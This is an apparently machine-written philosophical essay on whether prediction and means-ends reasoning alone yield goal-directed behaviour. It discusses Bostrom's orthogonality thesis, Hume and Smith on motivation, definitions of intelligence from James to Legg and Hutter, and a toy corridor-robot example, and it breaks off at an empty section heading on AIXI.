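# Whether Prediction and Means-Ends Reasoning Alone Yield Goal-Directed Behaviour

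## The question, its terms and a small example

Many definitions of intelligence in philosophy and AI research deliberately cover only a few skills and leave out wisdom, good character and the choice of worthwhile aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, for example, described intelligence as something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." Prediction is working out what will happen, and means-ends reasoning is working out how to bring a given thing about. What would a being with only those skills do? It might do nothing at all, or it might pursue any goal that somebody gave it. It might also pursue the goal badly, by taking whatever was nearest or by carrying on after a sensible person would have stopped.

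The question is much older than AI. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that thought by itself moves nothing, and that only thought aimed at an end leads to action.

Bostrom wanted to argue that an agent's goals and its intelligence can vary independently, so he needed a sense of "intelligence" that did not already include having sensible goals. He took his test case from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but denied that the man must be unintelligent, since he might forecast and plan his Tuesdays perfectly. Bostrom preferred this narrower sense of intelligence because it is the relevant one for working out what different kinds of systems would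 do.

The same phrase appears in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. According to the essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, the book contains three different conceptions of intelligence: this one, the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks humans can do, and a general mental power that varies along a single scale.

### The terms

Bostrom lists three skills: prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Planning is largely a combination of the other two, because a planner predicts where each available action would lead, then looks for the actions that lead to a given end. So only prediction and means-ends reasoning need separate definitions.

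*Prediction* means estimating what will happen, including what would follow from each available action. A driver who reckons that the motorway will take forty minutes and the coast road an hour has made two predictions. All predictions share a standard, which is how well they match the world. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the site If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of looking at the sky through a window. Any two good forecasters with the same information will expect the sky to be blue or grey, not plaid. There is no such common standard for goals. If Alice loves pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob is the other way round, then a pineapple pizza on the table is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Nobody can judge how well either of them ordered without knowing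 what they wanted.

*Means-ends reasoning* is finding actions that would bring about a given end. Jonathan Way's encyclopedia entry, *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of somebody who has decided to quit smoking and would do well to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers. Way's subject, *instrumental rationality*, is being good at taking the means to one's ends, which involves more than finding them. A smoker could know what would help and still go on buying cigarettes. Bostrom's definition does not separate the two, since he equates intelligence with "something like instrumental rationality" and then describes that as a skill. The difference matters because a being could be skilled at finding means without ever using that skill, but it must have ends to be good at taking the means to them.

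A *final goal* is an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one that it pursues because it helps to reach another. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave an example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. A man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain, because avoiding it is a final goal. A goal can be both final and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

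*Scoring* is any rule that ranks outcomes for an agent, such as Alice's ranking of pizzas. A *utility function* is a scoring that assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is for the agent. A *reward function*, the kind of scoring common in machine learning, gives the agent numbers as it acts. Grading forecasts for accuracy does not count as scoring here, because a weather forecaster can be right every day without preferring sun to rain.

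The last pair, *belief* and *desire*, is the hardest to define. Philosophers often start from an anecdote of Elizabeth Anscombe's, which Sobel and Copp (2001) retell in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose butter is on the list but margarine is in the basket. The shopper should change what is in the basket. If the detective has written "butter", the detective should change his notes. A desire is like the shopping list because it moves an agent to make the world fit it, while a belief, like the detective's record, is supposed to fit the world. Sobel and Copp reject attempts to turn this picture into a full theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on what the comparison literally means. The comparison is still useful for sorting the terms. The Internet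 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* places expecting on the belief side and hoping on the desire side, so prediction belongs with belief.

A person can want something without acting on the desire. On the most widely held theory, to want a mango is to be disposed to do whatever you believe would get you a mango. Janet, who craves a mango but has none and doesn't wish to go to the shop just now, still wants one. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, or to things seeming good. On any of these theories, a being with only prediction and means-ends reasoning appears to lack desires, even though it can predict events and work out how to bring about a given outcome.

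### A robot in a corridor

In a small example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor with five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. Cells 0 and 4 each contain a box. At each step, the robot can move one cell left, move one cell right, or stay put. When it enters a cell with a box, the box opens and the run ends.

The robot has both capacities. It predicts without error where each move leads, and it finds the shortest route to any cell it is given, such as one move to cell 0 or three moves to cell 4. It has no other abilities and, at first, no scoring.

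The robot predicts an outcome f(p) from each plan p, and a scoring function U gives each outcome a number. A standard planner chooses the plan with the largest U(f(p)). The table shows this calculation for three plans.

| Plan | Predicted outcome | No scoring | Left box 1, right box 5 | Left box 5, right box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left once | Left box opens | none | 1 | 5 |
| Move right three times | Right box opens | none | 5 | 1 |
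| Stay in cell 1 | No box opens | none | 0 | 0 |

Without scores for outcomes, the recipe cannot select a plan. Adding a U that gives every outcome the same number does not help, because all plans then tie for the maximum. The robot can predict exactly what each plan would do but has no basis for choosing one. Hume made the same point about people, writing that if an end left us wholly indifferent, "we should feel the same indifference towards the means."

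Standing still is only one of the tied plans, so the robot may do something else. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the general point that if an agent's reward is zero everywhere, every way of behaving is equally good, so the agent may behave arbitrarily. The robot's choice will depend on some detail of its program that has nothing to do with boxes. For example, if the program breaks ties by taking the first plan in alphabetical order, the robot will open the left box on every run, because "left" comes before "right" and "stay". An onlooker might well conclude that it likes the left box.

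The route-finder's preference for short routes doesn't make the agent stay where it is, even though staying put takes no moves. The route-finder compares only routes to the same cell, after someone has specified that cell. To let it compare a short trip to one cell with a long trip to another, a designer would have to assign a penalty to each move, which is already a scoring. The agent therefore needs a scoring, or at least a rule for ties, to stay put reliably, just as it does to open the box reliably.

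If opening the left box scores 1, opening the right box scores 5 and opening neither scores 0, the robot goes right through cells 2 and 3 and opens the box in cell 4. If the scores of the two boxes are swapped, it goes left. The two cases differ only in how the outcomes are ranked, since the robot makes the same predictions and can find the same routes in both.

The swap is a simple case of a general result. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, in any environment, any policy is the best one under some reward function. The robot could shuttle between cells 1 and 2 for ever and be doing as well as possible, provided that rewards attach to individual moves and not only to boxes. So even perfect prediction and means-ends reasoning put no limit on which behaviour is best.

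Real planning systems often have the same two-part design. In *ForeSay*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object into a basket without knocking anything on the way. At each decision, a predictor forecast the results of up to 500 candidate motions, and a separate score ranked the forecasts. The team kept the predictor the same and varied the score and its weight. When the score measured how closely each forecast resembled a picture of the finished scene, the arm made 97 safe placements in 264 trials. A different way of comparing the forecasts with the same picture gave 168, and scoring them against sentences that described the desired next scene gave 214. When the forecasts were not scored and only distance to a point above the basket counted, the arm disturbed something in every trial. All the scores were attempts to express one aim, so this was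 not a clean swap of goals like the one in the corridor, but it shows how much a robot's behaviour can depend on the ranking while the predictor stays the same.

The predictor came from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which trained a model to predict video and then gave it 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. The model could then plan a robot arm's movements, but people had to supply the subgoals.

### Four questions and four views

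"What would such an agent do?" is really several questions, and they can have different answers.

One question is whether prediction and means-ends reasoning produce any pursuit of goals at all. The corridor robot without a scoring suggests that they do not, but it is a toy example whose designer chose to leave the scoring out. A more complex system might acquire something that serves the same function, for instance while learning to predict.

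Another is whether the pursuit would be *short-sighted*, meaning it neglects later consequences. Suppose the robot scores the left box 1 and the right box 5 but works out only one step ahead. It finds the left box, misses the right one, and settles for 1. It can also settle for 1 if it looks far enough ahead but gives delayed outcomes less weight. Roboticists meet this problem in practice. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) found that even planners with a perfect predictor often fail when the target lies well beyond the number of steps they plan ahead.

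An agent could pursue a goal far-sightedly and still be *mindless*, meaning that it doesn't grasp what the goal is for, doesn't notice that the goal is absurd, and can't revise it. If the robot's owner typed 5 for the right box by mistake and the box holds only dust, the robot will still make its three moves and open it every time.

A final question is whether an agent like this should be called intelligent. The answer depends partly on how we use the word, and may depend on which capacities the agent has. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), for example, surveys several standard definitions of intelligence and concludes that prediction alone satisfies none of them.

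There are four main views on these questions. Philosophers in Hume's tradition, and many AI researchers, think that prediction and means-ends reasoning can be used to pursue any goal but can't provide one. Some cognitive scientists think that prediction can take the place of desire, because an agent may act to make its own expectations come true. Others, including the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, think that practical reason requires more than skill with means, and that a real agent must also be able to judge whether its ends are worth pursuing. Interpretationists think that an agent has a goal when its behaviour as a whole makes good sense if we assume it has that goal, whatever its internal mechanism.

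## What the minimal definitions count as intelligence

A robot that can predict the result of every move and find every route, but has no way to score outcomes, counts as intelligent under some definitions but not others. The definitions differ mainly in whether an agent must have a goal and where that goal comes from.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains about seventy definitions, eighteen of them by AI researchers. Ten of those eighteen mention goals or ends, and none of the ten requires the goals to be good. The psychologists in the collection are more divided. Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, or good sense. Cyril Burt wanted to measure something "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and tried to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and interest.

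A *minimal* definition requires only prediction, success at reaching goals, or both. Binet's definition is probably not minimal, because it requires good sense, which seems to include some idea of what is worth doing.

### Fixed ends and varied means

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. A frog at the bottom of a pail of water swims straight up for air, just as a bubble does. If an upturned jar blocks the way, the bubble stays under it, while the frog searches until it finds a way round the rim.

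James took this combination of a fixed end and varying means as the mark of mind. His test was whether a creature tries another way to reach the same end when something blocks the usual one. A useful result was not enough for him, because digestion and plant growth also have useful results, and most people attribute those to automatic mechanism. He reported experiments in which a headless frog wiped acid off its right knee with its right foot, and often used the left foot after the experimenter had amputated the right. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord was intelligent. James declined to judge whether they were right, but noted that they were relying on the same test.

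The corridor robot passes an easy version of this test when the right box scores 5 and the left box scores 1. If it starts in cell 3 instead of cell 1, it opens the same box after one move instead of three. Without scores for the boxes, it fails because it has no goal to keep constant when its starting position changes.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, applied much the same standard to computers. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they judged a system's intelligence by how well it can "achieve stated ends" when its task varies or becomes difficult. Because the ends are stated, a user can supply them.

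In the late 1950s Newell and Simon, with Cliff Shaw, had written a program that worked this way, the General Problem Solver. Using a method called *means-ends analysis*, it compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, and the program applies the same method to it.

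In this example of the method, the corridor has a locked door between cells 3 and 4, and the key is in cell 1. The robot can pick up keys and unlock doors. It starts in cell 1 without the key, and its goal is to be in cell 4.

| Current goal | Difference | Action chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in cell 4 | Three cells away | Move right | The robot reaches cell 3, where the door blocks it |
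| Open the door | Door locked | Unlock | Impossible without the key |
| Hold the key | Key two cells away | Move left twice, pick up | The robot has the key, in cell 1 |
| Open the door | Door out of reach | Move right twice, unlock | The door opens |
| Be in cell 4 | One cell away | Move right | The box opens |

The robot walks away from the box to reach it, much as Romeo might walk away from Juliet to fetch a ladder. It takes nine actions, but could have finished in five by picking up the key first.

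UT Austin's *Problems with GPS* lists further weaknesses. The difference from the goal can be a poor guide to action, as in chess, where knowing that you want checkmate doesn't tell you how to open. Reaching a subgoal can also undo progress towards the main goal and send the program round in a loop. This could happen on the trip back for the key, because a robot that forgot about the key and only compared cells again would return to the locked door.

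John McCarthy, another founder of the field, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck. Two people may plan a climb equally well even if only one is strong enough to complete it. McCarthy's definition can also include an ability that nobody is using, so the corridor robot without a scoring might qualify, because it has the computational part and lacks only a goal.

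Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, treats AI as the building of rational agents, which act to do well by some measure of performance. Xin Guan's *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* sets out several standards of rationality that Russell distinguished. A *perfectly rational* agent does as well as any agent could. A *calculatively rational* agent would do so if it had unlimited speed and memory. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would meet this standard but run out of time in every real game. Russell preferred *bounded optimality*, which requires only that a program do as well as any program could on the same machine. All these standards need a measure of performance, but none restricts what that measure may reward.

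### Legg and Hutter's measure

From the features that most often recurred in their collection, Legg and Hutter drew their own definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave it a mathematical form, called *universal intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that generates the environment, so it is smaller for simpler environments. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. Σ adds up the weight times V(π, μ) for every environment a computer could generate.

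Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 0.9 in the first and 0 in the other two, while an all-rounder scores 0.6 in each.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist: score | Specialist: weighted | All-rounder: score | All-rounder: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
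| Second | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| Total | | | **0.45** | | **0.525** |

The all-rounder scores higher, and would even if the specialist were perfect in the first environment, since the specialist's score would then be only 0.5. But the ranking depends on the programming language used to measure the programs. In a language that needed 4 and 5 bits for the second and third environments, their weights would fall to 1/16 and 1/32, and the all-rounder's score would drop to about 0.36, below the specialist's unchanged 0.45. There is no agreed way to choose the language. Also, no program can calculate K for every environment, so people can only approximate the measure.

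The formula puts the goal in the environment, in the form of rewards, and this matters more for an agent with only prediction and means-ends reasoning. The corridor with the better box on the right and the corridor with the better box on the left are therefore two different environments. If we divide the boxes' scores by 5 to bring them between 0 and 1, a robot that ignores rewards and always goes left, because "left" comes first in the alphabet, scores 0.2 when the better box is on the right and 1 when it is on the left. A robot that plans for the reward scores 1 in both corridors, leaving aside the time it would need to find out which box is better.

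A robot that predicts and plans flawlessly, but whose own aim is to stay in cell 1, achieves that aim every time and scores 0 in both corridors. The measure therefore combines skill with a readiness to pursue whatever reward the environment provides, and skill alone doesn't guarantee a good score. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score because it has both the skill and the readiness in full.

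### Prediction with something added

Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its companion site, divide the work of intelligence into prediction and *steering*, which means bringing about some outcomes rather than others. They compare intelligence to an engine, which is anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles both do this, though they have little in common inside. Their example of prediction is the stock market, where today's price of a company's shares is a decent guide to tomorrow's, and their example of steering is the chess program Stockfish, which drives the game towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries.

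We can state the common standard for predictions as a rule for paying forecasters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain. If we pay in proportion to the probability given to whatever happens, reporting 80 per cent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while falsely claiming certainty earns 0.8, so the forecaster has a reason to lie. If we pay by the natural logarithm of that probability instead, reporting 80 per cent averages about −0.50, while claiming 95 per cent averages −0.64 and claiming 60 per cent averages −0.59. The forecaster now does best by reporting the probability they believe. No similar rule exists for choosing which outcomes to aim for.

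Yudkowsky and Soares use Aesop's fox to illustrate what goes wrong when prediction and steering mix. The fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were probably sour, so he has let a failure of steering alter a prediction. If he believes this, he may later turn down grapes that he could easily have had.

Another group of definitions starts from prediction and adds to it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that if predicting well were enough, weather and earthquake forecasting systems would be intelligent. Two people may both predict rain, though only one takes an umbrella. A student walking to school may predict that she will be late, but that prediction doesn't explain why she starts to run. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

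For Chen, benefiting involves two further abilities: thinking of possible actions and assigning value to states. The second is a form of scoring, so the corridor robot without scoring fails Chen's definition, however good its predictions are. The definition therefore depends on what counts as a benefit. An observer who believes that licking a wound helps it heal will call a dog's licking intelligent, while one who believes it causes infection won't. Chen accepts this, arguing that the everyday idea of intelligence already depends partly on beliefs and desires. The benefit also need not go to the agent, since a parent may work hard entirely for their family.

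*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) is about living things and treats prediction as a means of control. An organism has to keep variables such as temperature and energy within limits, and accurate predictions help it do so without wasting effort. A tick waiting on a plant drops when it detects a chemical that mammals give off. If it misses the animal, it has to spend energy climbing back up, so it benefits from judging correctly where the smell comes from. New Caledonian crows can do much more, such as bending a wire into a hook to get at food when they have no ready-made tool. Poth and colleagues stress this transfer of accurate predictions to new settings. They don't have to add a separate source of goals, because the need to stay alive provides one.

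*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* explicitly includes motivation in its definition of intelligence, alongside prediction, a grasp of cause and effect, and learning from experience. On this account, a purely predictive model learns which patterns go together but doesn't rank any of them as better or worse. The motivation can come from outside, so a program that cared about nothing and only followed instructions could still be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

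### A thermostat, a chess program and a weather forecaster

Whether a thermostat, a chess program or a weather program counts as intelligent depends on the definition. The thermostat switches a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The chess program searches through possible moves and replies. The weather program forecasts tomorrow's weather but does not act on the forecast.

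| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Weather program |
|---|---|---|---|
| James: fixed end, varied means | No. It has one response, and repeats it if the heater breaks | Yes, within chess | No. It pursues no end |
| Newell and Simon: stated ends despite difficulties | Barely. One end, one kind of difficulty | Yes, within chess | Only if accuracy counts as its end |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across environments | Close to zero | Low, because it does well in so few environments | Low, for the same reason |
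| If Anyone Builds It: prediction and steering | A trace of steering | Strong steering in a narrow field | Strong prediction, almost no steering |
| Chen: prediction and benefit | No. It predicts nothing | Arguably, within chess | No. It gains nothing from its forecasts |
| Poth and colleagues: accurate prediction for control | Control by feedback, without foresight | Foresight that doesn't transfer to other settings | Prediction without control |

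Some of these entries could change on a different reading. Poth and colleagues note that one can interpret the temperature set on a thermostat as a prediction, which the heater then makes true. People also disagree about whether a thermostat has an end at all. On Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a thing has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well, which makes it easy for a thermostat to qualify.

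Chen discusses David Gamez's argument that, for a machine designed with a single goal, producing accurate output is the same as achieving the goal. By this argument, the weather program achieves the goal of forecasting correctly. But the program's builders want that accuracy. The program doesn't compare a world in which it forecasts well with one in which it forecasts badly, and then act to bring about the first. Both sides can accept this description and still disagree about whether to call the program intelligent, so their dispute is only about the word "intelligent".

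Chen borrows a way of handling such disputes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought that when scientists replace a loose everyday term with an exact one, there is strictly no right answer, though some answers are more satisfactory than others. A good replacement stays close to ordinary use, is exact and simple, and leads to useful discoveries. For example, zoologists did well to adopt a concept of fish that excludes whales, even though many people had called whales fish. Yudkowsky and Soares express a similar view on If Anyone Builds It, where they write that "words are just words."

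### Success without thought

Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no definition of intelligence based on behaviour alone can be right. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation of up to an hour that two people could type to each other, and store the list in a machine. When somebody types a sentence, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person for an hour, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because all the thinking had gone on in the programmers' heads.

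In the corridor, likewise, a robot with a table that reads "in cell 1, go right; in cell 2, go right; in cell 3, go right" behaves exactly like the planner when the right box scores 5. If we swap the scores, only the planner turns round, so James's test distinguishes the two robots until the programmers add rows for the swapped scores. If each box can have any whole-number score from 0 to 9, there are 100 combinations, and a table with 300 rows covers them all for the three middle cells. A wider range of tests therefore doesn't answer Block's objection, since a larger table can always match the planner over any limited period. Legg and Hutter's measure would rate the two robots as equally intelligent.

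One reply is that nobody could build the conversation machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a conversation of a hundred words could go 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A planner avoids this growth by working out each answer as needed. A corridor of 100 cells would require 9,800 rows in the table but no extra lines in the planner's program. So if a machine small enough to exist performs well in a wide range of situations, that is strong evidence that it isn't just looking up answers.

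Block anticipated this reply. His point was about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only needs to be possible. His argument is strong against definitions meant to capture that concept, but it has much less force against someone who uses "intelligence" to mean broad competence and wants to know what a real system will do next. Block and this person can agree on every line the machine would print, but they may still disagree about whether any thought produces those lines. That is a real question about minds, and it would remain even if both stopped using the word "intelligence".

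Guan collects more ordinary cases of success without intelligence. A student may solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure a teacher taught. Mary, who knows nothing about investment, outperforms a talented entrepreneur because she loves her house too much to sell it and its price rises very fast. There are also cases of intelligence with less success. Peter has never heard of Pythagoras's theorem, so he finds the long side of a right-angled triangle by drawing it carefully and measuring it with a ruler. It was clever of Peter to think of this, but the method is slow, and someone with the same brain who knew the theorem would do far better.

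A defender of the goal-based definitions can reply that one success doesn't show much and we should judge agents by how they do across many tasks. If house prices fell, Mary would still keep her house and lose money. The student would be stuck on a problem that didn't fit the procedure, while Peter would probably find a way round the next gap in his knowledge. This seems a good reply to the cases of luck and blind procedure, and James's test already includes it. Guan thinks the difficulty then becomes choosing the tasks, because a machine may do well on a narrow set, such as an IQ test, without being intelligent. Guan concludes that an agent also needs a network of motivations and the ability to adapt.

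### Skill and the cost of learning it

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so the skill reflects their effort and the size of the data set. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Block's machine would score very badly on this measure, since its makers put in all its knowledge and it learns nothing.

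Suppose an environment lasts for 100 rounds and gives a reward of 0.01 for each correct answer. One agent needs 10 rounds to find the rule and is right from then on, so its total is 0.90. Another needs 60 rounds and gets 0.40. A third has the rule built in and gets 1.00. Legg and Hutter regard learning as implicit in their definition, and it does rank the quick learner well above the slow one, because time spent learning reduces reward. But it ranks the agent that learned nothing highest, which is what Chollet objected to. The definition also ranks all-rounders above specialists, and this reduces the problem because it is harder to build in the answers to many environments, but it doesn't remove it.

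Chen objects to defining intelligence as efficiency for two reasons. The same learner may improve quickly at one stage and slowly at another, so it is unclear which rate to use. Measuring efficiency alone would also push researchers to build quick learners instead of systems that are already good at something useful. Most patients, for example, would still choose an excellent surgeon who took twenty years to become one.

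This dispute is partly about the word "intelligence", since one can measure skill and learning speed separately and call either one intelligence. It is also partly about a factual question, which is whether skill or learning speed better predicts how well a system will handle an unfamiliar task. Neither answer would give the system a goal. Measuring how fast a learner improves requires a standard for telling success from failure, and in Chollet's scheme that standard comes with the task.

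### Bostrom's three senses

The charge that Bostrom switches between three senses of "intelligence" in *Superintelligence* is more serious, because it concerns whether an argument is valid. The three senses are the range of human cognitive abilities, a single scale rather like IQ, and skill at prediction and means-ends reasoning.

According to the charge, different steps of the book's argument need different senses of intelligence. Bostrom suggests that a machine better than people at designing AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate, because each improvement would make it better at designing AI. Skill at designing AI is one of the human abilities in the first sense, but steady acceleration seems to require a single quantity that can grow, as in the second. Bostrom again seems to need the first sense when he credits the machine with persuasion, scientific research and other powers.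 He relies on the third when he argues that the same machine might care only about making paperclips. But the abilities in the first sense include reflecting on one's own aims and thinking about what makes a life good, and a machine with those abilities might well reconsider that aim. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a similar charge using two senses instead of three.

Bostrom has some good replies. *The Superintelligent Will* explicitly defines intelligence in the third sense, so its claim that such an intelligence could have almost any goal doesn't depend on a switch of meaning. A system that is intelligent in one sense may also tend to be intelligent in the others. If it were extremely good at finding means, it would have a reason to learn persuasion whenever persuasion would help, and it might acquire many abilities of the first kind this way. A few underlying skills may also account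 for most human abilities, in which case a single scale would be less artificial than it looks. These are empirical claims, though, and an argument that moves from one sense to another needs evidence for them.

Calling the third kind of skill "intelligence" is a choice of word, and critics who prefer the broader meaning can use another. A separate question is whether a system with the full range of human abilities could reflect on an absurd goal and still keep it. Many people have known a great deal about literature and moral philosophy and still had terrible aims, which suggests that reflection doesn't reliably correct goals. However, none of those people cared only about something as absurd as paperclips.

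## The view that any goal will do, provided one is supplied

The idea that a machine could combine great skill with an absurd aim goes back to David Hume's account of motivation. On this account, prediction and means-ends reasoning do not motivate action by themselves, but an agent can use them to pursue any desire it has. The corridor robot fits this description well, since only the scores give it a reason to open one box rather than the other.

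### Hume's argument and Smith's

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume divided reasoning into comparing ideas, as in mathematics, and working out causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt, and he learns from the total what sum will pay it. So arithmetic affects what he does only by informing his beliefs about causes and effects, and those beliefs matter only to someone who cares about the causes or the effects.

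Hume inferred that reason can't resist a desire either. Only an opposing impulse could hold a desire back, and if reason could supply one, it could also start an action unaided. When reason seems to defeat temptation, one desire is really defeating another. Hume thought people miss this because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that they feel like reasoning. Someone who turns down a third drink for the sake of the next morning cares about that morning, even if they feel no strong emotion.

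Hume also thought that a desire can't be true or false, because it doesn't represent anything. A desire can therefore be contrary to reason only through a belief that comes with it. If I want a fruit because I think it is delicious, I will stop wanting it when you convince me that it isn't. If I have made no such mistake, my desire isn't contrary to reason, even if I prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger."

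The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a modern version of this view with two parts. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about means, and no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts from a desire. Someone who wants to be healthy can reason their way to wanting to exercise, but no one could do so from facts about the heart and lungs alone.

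In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith argued for the Humean view from the difference between beliefs and desires. Philosophers call the contrast between Anscombe's shopper and her detective a difference in *direction of fit*, and Smith turned it into a test. If someone looks into the shopper's basket and sees no butter, a belief that it contains butter will tend to disappear, while a desire that it contain butter will tend to last and will dispose the person to put some in.

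*Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich, 2009) sets out the argument that Smith built on this test. Anyone who has a reason that moves them to act has a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and only desires are states of that kind. So every reason that moves someone to act includes a desire, along with a belief that the action would help to satisfy it. In the corridor, the robot's forecasts serve as the belief and the scoring serves as the desire.

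Sobel and Copp find problems with the role of perception in Smith's test. In an optical illusion, someone who has measured two lines may still believe they are equal even though one looks longer, so a belief can survive a perception that seems to contradict it. Smith could reply that a perception counts only if the person accepts it, but accepting a perception is close to believing it, so the test would then explain belief partly in terms of belief.

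Bromwich disputes the claim that only desires supply goals. Smith thought no mental state could have both directions of fit, because it would have to disappear and persist on the same evidence. Bromwich answers that the two directions could concern different things. A woman who believes adultery is wrong would give up that belief if she met a decisive reason against it. The belief also disposes her to be faithful, but not to make adultery wrong, so there is no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think a judgement that something is good can lead to action without any earlier desire.

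Smith replied that depression can remove people's motivation while leaving their view of what is worthwhile intact. If so, the judgement and the motivation must be separate states. Bromwich objects that Smith asserted this without showing it, and that many clinical studies have found that depression also distorts thinking. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the two states are separate.

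The corridor robot remains stuck even if Bromwich is right that a belief disposes somebody to act as if it were true. The robot believes that the left box is one move away, and it can act as if that were true by going left, going right or staying put. A belief that somebody ought to open the left box might dispose it to go left, but forecasting moves and finding routes would never produce that belief. Whether Bromwich is right matters more for an agent that also forms beliefs about what is good.

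### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's claim about machines, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If intelligence and goals were the axes of a graph, at right angles (orthogonal) to each other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. An agent might be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. The argument is that searching intelligently for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for.

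Bostrom writes "more or less" because he allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to the system's decisions in the right way before it counts as the system's goal, and that connection may require some intelligence. An agent that could alter itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

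A critic of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that this discovery would move it to act. Hume's theory of motivation would rule that out, since it holds that beliefs alone move nobody. Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, however, and describes three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate.

An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override its own judgement about what is worth doing. An agent that counts sand, for example, could believe that counting sand is worthless and feel some pull to stop, but go on because its desire to count is stronger. This seems possible, since people often act against their own judgement.

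Alternatively, a highly intelligent agent might never form the motivating beliefs. Even if it needs to understand human values to predict human beings, it might not need to share them. An anthropologist can predict what a community will praise and condemn without sharing its values.

The last and weakest of the three arguments is that a system might be so unlike us that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. This helps only if somebody could build such a system to pursue any given goal, which is close to what Bostrom is trying to establish.

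Critics such as Korsgaard would deny that an agent with no way to assess its ends is fully rational. Bostrom can accept this, because his thesis is about intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Even if every fully rational agent would be moved by moral facts, an excellent planner could lack whatever ability is needed to grasp them.

### AIXI, a formula for the minimal agent

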